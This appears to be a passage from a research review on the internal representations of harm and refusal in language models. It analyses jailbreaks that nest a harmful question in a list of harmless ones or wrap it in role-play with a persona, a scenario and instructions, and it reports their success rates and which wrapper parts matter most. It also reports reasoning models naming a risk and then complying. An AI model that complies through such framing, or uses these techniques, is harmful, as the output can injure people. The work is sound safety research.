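*HARC* follows Zhao and colleagues and takes a difference in means at each of two positions, over 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, so its curve compares activations at different tokens. In early layers the two directions have little in common, perhaps because the template tokens have taken in little from the request. The peak could be the depth at which attention has carried information about harm forward, and the later fall could come from the answer-start position starting to encode the wording of the reply. This reading is plausible, but nobody has tested it by patching.

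Wu and colleagues' curve depends on how they defined the refusal axis. Rearranging the formula above gives

$$v_R \approx (n_{\text{harmful}} - n_{\text{harmless}}) - v_H$$

so the harm axis enters the refusal axis with a minus sign. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ by $(3,0)$ with the heads disabled and by $(2,1)$ in the normal model. The refusal axis is then $(-1,1)$, and its cosine similarity with the harm axis is −0.71. If the normal difference were $(3,1)$ instead, the refusal axis would be $(0,1)$ and the similarity zero. A small change in how disabling the heads affects the activations can therefore produce a strongly negative value. Because Wu and colleagues trained probes instead of subtracting averages, the formula holds only approximately for their axes, but some of the −0.9 may well come from the construction.

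Their interpretation is also hard to follow. They describe the early layers as a reflex in which recognising harm suppresses the answer. But a negative similarity, taken literally, means that moving the activation towards harm moves it away from refusal.

The mid-depth peak does not appear in every model either. In Qwen2.5-7B, *HARC* found a similarity of only 0.05 to 0.17 across most of the network, with a sharper rise at the last layer.

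Llorente-Saguer shows that the choice of tokens alone can change the direction substantially. In four small chat models, using the same prompts and layer, Llorente-Saguer computed one direction from all the tokens of the request and another from the last template token, as in Arditi and colleagues' method. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of roughly 0.3. Removing the second direction from the activations barely changed detection based on the whole request. But both directions separated harmful from harmless prompts well, with AUROC above 0.9 even when each was applied to the other's activations.

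A low cosine similarity is weak evidence that one direction represents harm and the other refusal, because a model may just store related information differently at different tokens. The better evidence for separate representations is behavioural. The exceptions grouped differently at the two positions, and the replies moved in opposite directions.

### How the harm direction forms during training

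Since base models already separate harmful from harmless prompts, the representation must start to form before chat training. To find out when, Maruyama and Pace studied 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, saved between the start of training and the finished chat model. For each checkpoint, they computed the difference between the mean layer 15 activations for harmful and harmless prompts.

Near the start of training, when the weights were essentially random, the direction already separated the two groups with an AUROC of around 0.9. A random network can't have learned anything about harm, so the score must reflect differences in wording. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model paraphrase the test prompts, early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories but stayed close to the maximum for violence and privacy, so some other cue remained in those two.

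The cleanest comparison used harmless prompts that other researchers had made from harmful ones by replacing the harmful content and keeping the sentence structure. On these prompts, a probe on the untrained network scored near chance, and the score rose during training. This is much better evidence that the model learns something about harm itself. It also means that a high probe score on ordinary prompt sets, which produced most of the scores above, is weak evidence that the probe has found harm rather than vocabulary.

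The steering results were similar. Directions from the earliest versions made the finished chat model incoherent or had no reliable effect on refusal. Directions from about 100,000 training steps onwards changed its refusal rate predictably, and directions from after chat training began worked much better.

The direction shifted most between the base model and the first stage of chat training. Llorente-Saguer measured this shift in other families as the angle between the base and chat models' directions. The angle was 17 to 39 degrees in the two Qwen families and Llama 3.2, where the base model's direction still worked nearly as well in the chat model as the chat model's own. In Gemma 3 it was 73 degrees. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless prompts, the base direction caught 18 percent of harmful prompts in the Gemma chat model, while the chat model's own direction caught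 75 percent.

The refusal direction carries over less well from the base model. When Du and colleagues removed the base model's refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, almost all refusals remained. The simplest explanation is that models learn most of their representation of harm in pretraining, and that chat training changes it somewhat and connects it to refusal.

### One harm direction or many?

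Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions vary across risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. Maruyama and Pace examined seven categories in OLMo. Throughout training, the directions for violence, drugs and weapons, financial crime and non-violent crime stayed close together. Those for discrimination and hate speech were further away, and the one for privacy violations was furthest. Chat training brought privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to the general harm direction, but the categories never merged.

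Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, seem to find the opposite. They trained a linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured how many dimensions the probes' directions span. In every layer but one, a single dimension accounted for at least 95 percent of the directions' combined squared length. If all the directions were equally long and equally similar, this would require a cosine similarity of about 0.95 between any two. The directions in Qwen2-7B-Instruct were also close to one-dimensional, but less so.

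But the design makes similar directions likely. Shah and colleagues compared ten harmful prompts from each category with ten general-purpose instructions. With so few examples, a probe can succeed by learning any difference between questions about harm and ordinary instructions, such as their style, and that difference would be the same for every category. The probes averaged 90 percent accuracy on held-out prompts from the same sources but only 65 percent on prompts from other sources. The words that triggered them most strongly included "say", "top" and "stopped". When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe, the new one was also highly accurate, so the first direction did not hold everything that distinguished the category.

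Maruyama and Pace used 1,000 prompts per category, which strengthens their evidence that the categories differ. However, some of the structure was already visible in the untrained network and must come from wording, which weakens that evidence. The two results are compatible if the categories share a large common component and each also has a specific component that ten prompts are too few to reveal. A direction averaged over many kinds of harm would then register most harmful requests but could give a weak reading for some, such as a request about a person's private data. If that request were nested and the model answered it, a researcher could wrongly conclude from the weak reading that the model had failed to detect the harm, when the direction had measured it poorly.

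## A harmful question in a list of harmless ones

Batch prompting, or sending a language model several questions in one prompt, is a common way to save computation. It is also the simplest form of nesting. A harmful question in the list is worded just as it would be alone, so if a model answers it in the list but refuses it alone, disguise can't explain the difference.

In 2026, researchers placed harmful questions from JailbreakBench in lists of harmless ones, usually maths problems, and gave the lists to six models. Three were open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, and three were commercial ones as they stood in April, GPT-5.3-Chat, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash. An answer counted as harmful if at least two of three classifiers labelled it harmful. All six models often answered harmful questions in a list that they reliably refused when asked alone.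 The attack success rate on Qwen3-8B reached 82 percent.

The models still solved most school maths problems correctly when the problems came in lists. Phi-4's accuracy fell by less than a point, to 94 percent, and Llama's fell from 83 to 76 percent.

### Is it the list or the instructions?

The lists came with instructions about how to answer, some of which discouraged refusing. To test whether the instructions caused the harmful answers, the team also sent them with only the harmful question. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

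| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-4 | GPT-5.3-Chat | Claude 4.6 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Question alone, with instructions | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Question in a list, with instructions | 55 | 65 | 52 | 66 |

The instructions had almost no effect by themselves, and the team concludes that the list is the main cause. But this comparison doesn't include a list without the instructions, so it shows that the list was needed for the effect, not that it was enough by itself.

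Suppose a model refuses whenever its internal tendency to refuse is above zero. A plain harmful question puts it at 5, and the list and the instructions each lower it by 3. Either one alone leaves it at 2, so the model refuses, but together they bring it to −1, so it doesn't. This would produce much the same table, even though the instructions would contribute as much as the list. It is therefore still unclear how much of the effect comes from the list alone.

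### Harm at the question, less at the end

To see where the refusal was lost, the team trained two linear probes on layer 17 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. One read the last token of the request, and the other read the last token of the whole input. In a plain prompt, only a few template tokens separate these positions, but in a list, other questions can come between them. The team trained the probes on plain prompts from a pool of 520 harmful and 520 harmless ones. The probes were 99.5 and 100 percent accurate on held-out prompts.

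The team then applied the same probes to lists. Each probe gives a number between 0 and 1, its estimated probability of harm. At the harmful question the reading was 0.907. At the end of the input it fell as the list grew:

| Questions in the list | Reading at the end of the input |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.846 |
| 4 | 0.669 |
| 6 | 0.422 |
| 8 | 0.391 |
| 10 | 0.171 |

The team infers that the model still recognises the harmful question where it appears, but does not refuse because less and less of this recognition reaches the end of the input.

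The position of the harmful question may help explain the reading of 0.907. In the team's main tests, the harmful question came first or second in the list. If the probe tests used the same placement, the model had processed only the instructions and at most one harmless question before it, so its activation should resemble the one for a plain prompt. A harder test would put many harmless questions first. Readings at the harmless questions in the same list would also help, because high readings at all of them would mean that the list format had shifted the probe's readings. The probe may also have partly learned how sentences end, as Chang and colleagues found with harmfulness directions in smaller models.

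Even so, the model probably represented the harm in these lists, given the probe's high reading at the question. Whatever the probe detected there was also available to the model when it processed later tokens.

The falling readings at the end are harder to interpret because a probe trained on single short prompts may be inaccurate on lists. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short inputs generalise poorly to long ones. The gradual decline doesn't rule this out, since a longer list is less like the training prompts.

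The second probe may also measure refusal more than harm, given how activations grouped at the last token before the answer in the work of Zhao, Huang and colleagues. The fall could therefore mean that information about harm did not reach that token, or that it did but no refusal formed. A low reading is also not necessarily a mistake, because a list with nine harmless questions and one harmful one is mostly harmless, and the right response is to answer the nine and refuse the one.

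### The refusal signal in lists

The team also measured refusal more directly, using the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the last token of the input. This score also fell when the harmful question was in a list, including in Qwen. On a scale where plain harmless prompts score 0 and plain harmful prompts score 1, these lists averaged 0.147 across layers in one of the open models.

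A third measurement used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. The team plotted plain harmful and harmless prompts along these directions, and the two kinds formed separate regions. They then added the lists to the plot. As the lists got longer, their average position moved towards the harmless region.

These results agree with the second probe, but they are not independent evidence, because all three measurements use the end of the input. They also don't show that the weak signal caused the harmful answers. A direct test would strengthen the refusal direction at the end of the list and check whether the model then refuses the harmful question and still answers the others.

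The refusal score should not be read as a threshold for refusal either. After preference training on lists, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, attack success rates fell below 1 percent, but the score rose only to 0.404, well below its value for plain harmful prompts. A model can evidently refuse one question in a list even when the activation at the end does not resemble that of a plain harmful request.

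When Qwen3-8B was set to write out its reasoning before answering, the attack success rate fell from 82 to 65 percent. In one example the team gives, the reasoning labels the harmful question unsafe and raises the option of refusing, but the model then answers it anyway. The team describes this as overriding a refusal that had already been activated, which is a different failure from a refusal signal too weak to take effect. Both may occur, since the measurements of the weak signal don't cover the reasoning that the model writes afterwards.

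### Why more harmless questions might weaken the signal

The team calls the weakening "dilution". One way it could happen follows from the fact that an attention head's output is a weighted average:

$$o = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad \sum_i a_i = 1$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector from token $i$ and $a_i$ is the weight on it. Suppose a head spreads its weight evenly over the questions in a list, and only the harmful question contributes to refusal, with a value of 1. The head's contribution to refusal is then 1/2 with two questions, 1/4 with four and 1/10 with ten, so most of the loss comes from the first few added questions.

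Attack success rates rose steeply as the team added questions to short lists, then levelled off as the lists grew longer. The team says its internal measurements also level off, but the probe readings don't clearly do so, since they fell from 0.391 to 0.171 between eight and ten questions.

If harmless questions dilute the signal of harm, replacing some of them with harmful ones should strengthen it. In a test of this prediction, raising the number of harmful questions in a 12-question list from one to three lowered Llama's attack success rate from 55 to 32 percent and GPT-5.3-Chat's from 52 percent to zero. Because the format stayed the same, this is good evidence that the list format alone does not determine the outcome.

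When the harmless questions were related to the harmful one instead of being maths problems, the rate fell from 55 to 31 percent in Llama and from 65 to 12 percent in Phi-4. A harmless question about a dangerous subject may add to the harm signal and so dilute it less.

### Length and examples

A longer list also makes the prompt longer, and length can weaken refusal in other settings. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that length was the main factor in whether attacks succeeded with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, regardless of what the prompts contained.

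The list effect appears in much shorter prompts, of about 900 tokens. To separate length from the number of questions, the team tested Qwen3-8B with the same 12-question list but added irrelevant text until the prompt reached 4,000 tokens. The attack success rate went from 82 to 79 percent. Lengthening the list from 12 to 90 questions didn't raise the rate in Llama or Qwen either, so extra text does not explain the failure at these lengths.

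Far longer prompts can raise one model's refusal rate and lower another's. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to tasks for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out several steps. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to 40 percent, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80 to 10 percent. Both also became much worse at harmless tasks, so some of these changes may have little to do with safety training.

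Long documents can weaken safety even when nobody designed them to. In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) paired risky instructions with documents averaging about 5,400 words. Llama-3.1-8B responded safely to 74 percent of the instructions alone but to only 13 percent with the documents. Part of that gap comes from the scoring. The team tested each case twice, with the instruction before the document and then after it, and counted the case as safe only if both responses were safe. A model that responded safely 40 percent of the time in each order would score 16 percent if the two results were independent.

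Lu and colleagues found that related documents made responses less safe than unrelated ones, the opposite of the result for lists. This could be because a document about a dangerous subject can supply material for a harmful answer, while a related question in a list supplies none and may make the whole prompt look more suspicious.

Another possible explanation for the list effect is that models can pick up patterns from worked examples in the prompt, so a series of answered questions might lead them to answer the next one. The team gave Llama-3.1-8B either 12 or 128 questions with answers, all harmless or all harmful, and then the harmful question. The attack success rate was zero in every case. The lists that produced the effect contained questions without answers, so the model also had no pattern of compliance to copy before it began to write.

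### Attention to the harmful question

The team concludes that too little attention to the harmful question doesn't explain why a model answers it. They measured how much attention went to each part of the list while the model was writing its response to that question. The model attended to the question more when it gave a harmful answer than when it did not.

This result is weaker than it seems, because the attention may result from complying. A model has to keep attending to the question while it writes a detailed answer, but hardly needs to for a stock refusal. The measurement was also taken during the response, after the point where the probes showed a weak signal. Attention at the end of the input could have been spread too thinly over the list, as in the dilution example, and then returned to the harmful question once the model started answering it.

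Attention to the harmful request does seem to fall in at least one other setting. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen3-14B's attention to a harmful request and the refusal signal both weakened as the harmless reasoning before the answer grew longer.

### Position in the list

Attacks succeeded less often when the harmful question came last in the list. In lists of seven questions, the attack success rate against Llama was above 40 percent when the harmful question was in the first half and 5 percent when it was last. The rate against Phi-4 fell from 37 percent in first place to 3 percent in last. The rate against GPT-5.3-Chat fell less, from 51 to 33 percent.

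The last place in the list was not the least safe, which is evidence against another explanation, that each answer makes a model more likely to answer the next question. If that were true, the seventh place would be the least safe, because a model working through the list in order has already answered six questions by then.

The pattern fits the idea that harm information fades on its way to the end of the input, because a question in last place is closest to the end. But the question's position also affects when the model has to refuse, which could also explain the pattern. If the harmful question comes first, the model has to refuse almost as soon as it starts writing, whereas if it comes last, the model writes several answers first and a refusal could form at any point during them. Readings from the end of the input can't separate these explanations. Researchers would need to follow the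 refusal signal through the response, up to the point where the model reaches the harmful question.

### The shrinking reward gap

The team also looked for a cause in how developers train chat models. Many use a reward model, a separate network that learns to score answers roughly as people would. If it scores a refusal of a harmful question much higher than compliance, training on these scores pushes the model strongly towards refusing. The difference between the two scores is the reward gap:

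$$\Delta R = R_{\text{refusal}} - R_{\text{compliance}}$$

The probability that people prefer the refusal is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta R})$ in the usual formula for preferences. A gap $\Delta R$ of 4 gives 98 percent, while a gap of 0.5 gives only 62 percent.

The team tested four public reward models and found that the gap shrank as lists grew. Some shrinkage is reasonable when the refusal rejects the whole list, because the harmless questions also go unanswered. But the gap also shrank when the team compared full compliance with a selective refusal, which declines only the harmful question. Similar dilution could be responsible here, since a reward model may give nearly the same score to two long responses that differ in a single item.

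Reward models may also score lists badly just because they saw few of them in training. The team replies that the gap was still larger when the harmful question came last or when there were two harmful questions, even though the format was the same. The chat models also handled these lists more safely. The reward models must therefore be responding partly to the harmful content, but the unfamiliar format may still have had an effect.

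The larger difficulty is that the team used stand-ins for the developers' actual reward models, as it acknowledges. The argument also assumes that the developers' training included lists. If it contained hardly any, the simpler explanation is that refusal learned from single questions carries over poorly to lists. In either case, the reward gap concerns how the weakness might have arisen and can't show where the failure occurs inside a trained model.

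### Finding harm when asked to look for it

If harmless text dilutes harm in general, models should also get worse at pointing out harmful text when asked. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested this with Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They built numbered lists of 20 to 200 sentences from collections of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments, and asked the models to give the list numbers of the harmful sentences. They didn't examine refusals or activations.

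When Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, the models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences, and more of the sentences they picked were harmless. Yet the proportion the models marked as harmful stayed close to the true one. The researchers suggest that a long list gives a model a fair idea of how many sentences are harmful, but not enough information to tell which ones.

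Something similar might happen to refusal. If the end of the input mainly reflects how much of a list is harmful, the signal there would be weak with one harmful question in ten and stronger with two or three. That matches the effect of adding harmful questions. But refusing one item and answering the rest also requires identifying which item to refuse, and a measure of overall harm doesn't provide that.

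The two failures may not be the same, because position affects them differently. All three models generally found harmful sentences most reliably at the beginning of the list and least reliably at the end, although Mistral sometimes did slightly better in the middle. If models answered harmful questions in lists because they had overlooked them, they should refuse questions at the beginning most often, but they refuse those least. The comparison is loose, since insults are different from requests for help and the models were not the same. Ghorbanpour and Fraser also put the instruction to look for harm before the list, so the models could check each sentence as they read it, whereas a model reading an ordinary list of questions has no such instruction.

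## A harmful request inside role-play

A harmful request in a role-play prompt stays readable, as it does in a list, but the text around it is about the request. That text gives the model an identity, a reason for the request and instructions for answering it. The most detailed internal evidence comes from Chowdhury and colleagues, who put 920 harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, into four wrappers of their own. Each wrapper has a persona, a scenario containing the request, and closing instructions.

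The experiments mainly used Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B, with some tests on Qwen3-14B. The models refused between 41 and 99 percent of the plain harmful requests, depending on the model and test set. On average, they refused between 0 and 10 percent of the requests inside the wrappers.

### Four prompts for every request

Chowdhury and colleagues presented each harmful request and its harmless counterpart both plain and wrapped, giving four prompts. Their reference, $r$, is the difference in means between the plain harmful and plain harmless requests. The wrapped contrast, $\delta$, is the same difference between the wrapped requests, so any effect the wrapper has on all requests alike cancels out.

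They computed both contrasts twice, once averaged over all the tokens of the request and once over the template tokens just before the answer. They also split the requests by outcome. A refusal counts as reversed if the model refused the plain request but not the wrapped one, and as retained if it refused both. In some reversed cases, the answer to the wrapped request was not harmful.

### The projection score

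The projection score measures how much of the plain contrast survives in the wrapper:

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means that wrapped harmful and harmless requests differ along the plain contrast as much as plain ones do. A score of 0 means that they don't differ along it at all. Suppose the reference is $(4,0)$ and the wrapped contrast is $(0.4,1)$. Then

$$\rho = \frac{0.4 \times 4 + 1 \times 0}{4^2 + 0^2} = \frac{1.6}{16} = 0.1$$

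so a tenth of the original contrast is left. The two kinds of request now also differ by 1 in the second coordinate, which the score ignores.

These are the scores on AdvBench, averaged over the last quarter of the layers:

| Model | Request, reversed | Request, retained | Answer start, reversed | Answer start, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
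| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

At the request, the scores hardly depend on whether the model went on to refuse. At the answer start, reversed refusals score less than half as high as retained ones. The pattern is the same on HarmBench, with somewhat higher scores at the answer start, 0.17 to 0.25 for reversed refusals and 0.35 to 0.40 for retained ones. This is what one would expect if the models encoded the harm but it did not lead them to refuse.

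Chowdhury and colleagues point out, however, that the high scores at the request partly result from the way they are measured. The closing instructions come after the request, so only the persona and the scenario could have lowered those scores. A harmful request and its counterpart also have to differ in some words, so a contrast averaged over the request's tokens will pick up systematic differences in vocabulary as well as harm.

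### What a low score can mean

A low score can come from a shorter contrast, one that points in a different direction, or both. In the example above, the wrapped contrast is 27 percent as long as the reference and has a cosine similarity of 0.37 with it, and the product of the two is 0.1. In Llama on AdvBench, the contrast for reversed refusals kept 99 percent of its length at the request. At the answer start it had both shrunk and turned, with only 29 percent of its length left and a cosine similarity of 0.47 with the reference. Neither figure measures how much information about harm a probe could still recover at that point.

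The score is also a difference between two averages, so it could shrink because the harmful average fell or because the harmless average rose. Suppose that along the reference direction plain harmless requests average 1 and plain harmful ones average 5. A wrapped contrast of 0.4 could come from averages of 1.0 and 1.4, or from averages of 4.6 and 5.0. In the second case the wrapper would have made the harmless requests look harmful too, and the models should have refused both. Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 refused at most 2.2 percent of the harmless requests in any wrapper, which makes the first case more likely.

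There is also no score below which a model stops refusing. On AdvBench, retained refusals kept less than a third of the plain contrast. In Llama, reversed refusals in one wrapper scored 0.26, higher than retained refusals in two other wrappers, although those two groups contained only four and five requests.

Small groups are a general problem here because the wrappers left few refusals to study. Qwen2.5 retained no refusals on AdvBench in one wrapper and two in another, and Qwen3-14B retained none anywhere. Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the comparison with a single reference computed from separate requests, requiring a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 retained refusals per wrapper. The gap remained in each case, but with a minimum of 10 it rested on two wrappers for Llama and Qwen2.5 and one for Gemma.

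For Llama and Qwen, the plain prompts also included a system message that the wrapped prompts lacked, so removing it could account for some of the drop from plain to wrapped. It can't explain the gap between reversed and retained refusals, because the message was removed for both groups. Gemma had no system message in either condition and shows the same pattern.

Gemma's labels are less reliable, however. The researchers identified its refusals by searching for stock phrases, and found refusals for 53 percent of the plain AdvBench requests. When a language model judged new answers to about half of those requests, it found refusals for 99 percent of them. The two runs are not strictly comparable, but the phrase search probably missed many of Gemma's refusals.

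The pattern extends beyond the original models and wrappers. In Llama-3.1-70B, one wrapper raised the share of harmful answers from 3 to 34 percent. Requests that the model refused without the wrapper but answered harmfully with it scored 0.74 at the request and 0.07 at the start of the answer, averaged over all layers. Requests that it still refused with the wrapper scored 0.17 at the start of the answer. Role-play prompts written by a program gave similar scores in the three smaller models.

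### How the parts of the wrapper interact

To find out which part of the wrapper matters, Chowdhury and colleagues tested every combination of persona, scenario and instructions on 457 pairs of requests. All the combinations used the same chat template, which removes the problem with the system message. On average, Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 gave harmful answers to 14 percent of the plain harmful requests. Adding a single part raised this by 4 to 13 percentage points. The full wrapper raised it to 80 percent, compared with the roughly 36 percent expected if the three effects added up.

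The combined effect can exceed the sum of the separate effects even if the parts do not interact inside the model. If each part lowers the tendency to refuse by the same amount, one alone may leave the model above its threshold for refusing, while three together take it below. The excess therefore shows that no single part explains the effect, but it shows little about how the parts combine inside the model.

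The effect of each part also depends on which others are present. The scenario and the instructions strengthened each other considerably when there was no persona, but not when there was one, perhaps because the persona had already made the share of harmful answers high and left less room for it to rise. The judge marked about a sixth of all the responses as uncertain, and if enough of those labels were wrong, the interaction could have the opposite sign. The large effects of adding a scenario to the instructions, or instructions to a scenario, would remain even if those responses were relabelled in the least favourable way.

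A model that doesn't refuse won't necessarily give a harmful answer. Two combinations each left the refusal rate at 24 percent, but one produced harmful answers 51 percent of the time and the other 66 percent.

### Restoring refusal and what it costs

If the weak contrast at the answer start causes the harmful answers, restoring it should bring the refusals back. Chowdhury and colleagues computed what the wrapper removed, $r - \delta$, and added it to the answer-start activations of the wrapped harmful requests. In the example, this repair direction is $(4,0) - (0.4,1) = (3.6,-1)$. At the best layer and strength, the repair raised refusal to 100 percent in every Llama test and to 71–100 percent in Gemma and Qwen2.5. Removing the plain contrast from plain harmful requests stopped up to 97 percent of refusals.

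This is good evidence that activations at the start of the answer can control refusal, but weaker evidence that the lost contrast caused the harmful answers. The repair direction consists largely of the plain contrast, and Arditi and colleagues had already shown that adding such a direction makes models refuse even harmless requests. The researchers also built and tested the repair on the same requests.

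Qwen3-14B fits the account less well. The repair raised its refusals on AdvBench by 99 to 100 points in two wrappers but by only 0.2 points in a third. Removing the plain contrast lowered its refusals of plain AdvBench requests by at most 6 points. Chowdhury and colleagues tried only one strength on this model, so another might have worked better.

A later test used 258 pairs of harmful requests and harmless counterparts from AdvBench. None had been used to choose the test's settings, although at least some had appeared in earlier analyses. The researchers started with a prompt that had instructions but no persona, and measured how adding the scenario shifted the activations at the start of the answer. They then reversed this shift, applying the same edit to the harmful and harmless requests. The table gives the changes in percentage points, averaged over two wrappers and two layers.

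| Model | Harmful answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 | +59.2 | +33.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −71.7 | +74.6 | +87.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 | +36.1 | +13.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 | +13.9 | +0.3 |

In Gemma, the edit made the model refuse 89 percent of the harmless requests, so it restored refusal but not the ability to tell which requests to refuse. The Llama average combines very different results from neighbouring layers. At layer 12, the edit reduced harmful answers by 25 to 31 points and increased refusals of harmless requests by about one point. At layer 13, it reduced harmful answers by 71 to 91 points but increased refusals of harmless requests by 66 to 67 points. Chowdhury and colleagues present these edits as a way to study the model, not as a defence.

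The effect of an edit also depends on its position. In related tests on the three main models, edits at the start of the answer raised refusal by 35 to 75 points, while the same edits at the last tokens of the request raised it by less than 3. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect. The comparison somewhat favours the start of the answer, because the researchers had picked layers where editing that position worked. By those layers, attention may already have carried most of the relevant information from the request to the start of the answer.

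### Three heads, one MLP and no pathway

Steering changes the whole activation, so it can't show which components produced the change. To find those components, Chowdhury and colleagues used activation patching in Llama-3.1-8B, with one role-play scenario and requests from AdvBench. They ran each request with and without the scenario, then copied the outputs of chosen components at the start of the answer from the run without the scenario into the run with it.

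Patching three attention heads in layer 15 together reduced harmful answers by 56 points and raised refusals by 63. In the same kind of comparison between runs with and without the instructions, patching the MLP in layer 10 reduced harmful answers by 33 points, and patching three heads in layer 12 reduced them by 30.

Unlike steering, these replacements changed refusals of harmless requests by less than one point. This is probably because steering adds the same vector to every prompt, whereas patching gives each request its own outputs from the run without the wrapper. For a harmless request, those outputs do little to promote refusal. A practical defence couldn't easily copy this, since it would have to know how to remove the wrapper.

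Patching's small effect on harmless requests is also less reassuring than it looks, because Llama gave useful help with only 14 percent of them in this setting before any patching, and 57 percent of its answers were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. The judge also labelled 31 percent of the answers to harmless requests as harmful. Either the wrapper led the model to produce harmful material unasked or the judge made mistakes, and we can't tell which from the counts.

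The selected heads had larger effects than random groups from the same layer, but one random group raised harmful answers by 16 points and another lowered them by 37, probably because it happened to include one of the three selected heads. In the reverse transfer, copying the three layer 15 heads' outputs from the run with the scenario into the run without it added only 21 points of harmful answers, so these heads influence refusal but don't fully control it.

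Chowdhury and colleagues then tried to trace how the effect passes from one component to another. If the layer 10 MLP worked through the selected heads in layer 12, restoring those heads' original outputs after patching the MLP should have cancelled much of the effect. On 32 requests, patching the MLP alone reduced harmful answers by 41 points, and the reduction was still 41 points with the heads restored. Restoring random heads instead weakened it slightly, to 34 points. A similar search downstream of the layer 15 heads found some components whose restoration weakened the effect, but restoring nearby control components weakened it just as much.

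The search for the layer 15 heads' function was also inconclusive. The heads responded to a change in the model's task in the scenario, but also to rewordings that kept the meaning the same.

A failed test of this kind doesn't show that the components are independent, because the effect could travel by several routes at once. But it means that "safety relay" only describes a pattern in which the contrast is strong at the request and weak at the start of the answer. The experiments don't identify a mechanism that carries information about harm from the request to the start of the answer, or establish whether the influential heads work through the contrast that the projection score measures.

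### When the written reasoning admits the risk

Reasoning before the answer gives a model another chance to refuse, but it did not help Qwen3-14B much. With reasoning switched on, the model still gave harmful answers to 91 percent of the wrapped AdvBench requests and 88 percent of the wrapped HarmBench requests. Chowdhury and colleagues measured the score at the answer start before the reasoning began, so it can't explain what happened during the reasoning.

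Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing-but-Doing*, gave eight models 400 role-play cases built from 80 fictional characters, who ranged from moral paragons to villains. They then used a language model to judge whether the written reasoning identified a risk and how it justified complying.

Compliance depended heavily on the character the model played. Without role-play, Qwen3-32B complied with 58 percent of the harmful tasks and DeepSeek-V3.2 with 46 percent. Both complied with 16 percent when playing moral paragons, and with 86 and 84 percent respectively when playing villains. The sharpest rise was between flawed but good characters and egoists, where Qwen3-32B's compliance went from 27 to 84 percent. Role-play can therefore make a model safer or less safe, and a study that tests only one kind of persona will miss one of these effects.

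Risk recognition appeared in the reasoning in 54 percent of villain cases for Qwen3-8B, 64 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 66 percent for Qwen3-32B. For all three models, about nine in ten cases contained what Qin and colleagues call moral justification, such as arguing that staying true to the character requires an answer. They borrow the term from the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of how people excuse their own wrongdoing, but use it to describe patterns in the text without attributing psychological states to the models. For the open model gpt-oss-20b, the reasoning included risk recognition in 93 percent of cases but seldom a justification for complying, and the model mostly broke character.

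The paper also states that in 92 percent of successful villain cases, the justification came after the model had identified the harm. That can't be right for Qwen3-32B, which complied in 86 percent of its villain cases. Ninety-two percent of those would be 79 percent of the total, but its reasoning recognised any risk in only 66 percent. It is fair to say that these models often name a risk and then comply, but not that they almost always do.

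When the reasoning names the risk, the model can't have missed the harm altogether. Either recognizing the harm did not lead to refusal, or something overrode a refusal that had begun to form, and we can't tell which from the text alone. A judge that saw only the reasoning predicted, with 93.5 percent agreement, whether the model would comply. The reasoning is therefore closely tied to the answer, but it may not be the cause, since earlier activations could have shaped both. Qin and colleagues then trained models to refuse in character, for reasons the character might have. They report that this reduced harmful answers and damaged the role-play less than standard safety training did.

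### Personas as directions

The difference between paragons and villains suggests that the model represents the persona separately. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this representation in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles and averaged its activations over the response tokens to get a vector for each role. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the model's ordinary behaviour minus the mean of the role vectors. Roles such as evaluator and consultant lie towards the Assistant end, while ghost and bard lie towards the other.

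They then used prompts that told the models to adopt personas likely to comply with harmful requests. The models gave harmful responses to between 65 and 89 percent of these prompts, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent for the questions alone. Steering towards the Assistant end made harmful responses much rarer, but refusals rose only slightly and only in some models, so counting refusals would have missed most of the improvement. The models mostly still engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer. For example, Llama, playing an environmental extremist, suggested boycotts instead of sabotage.

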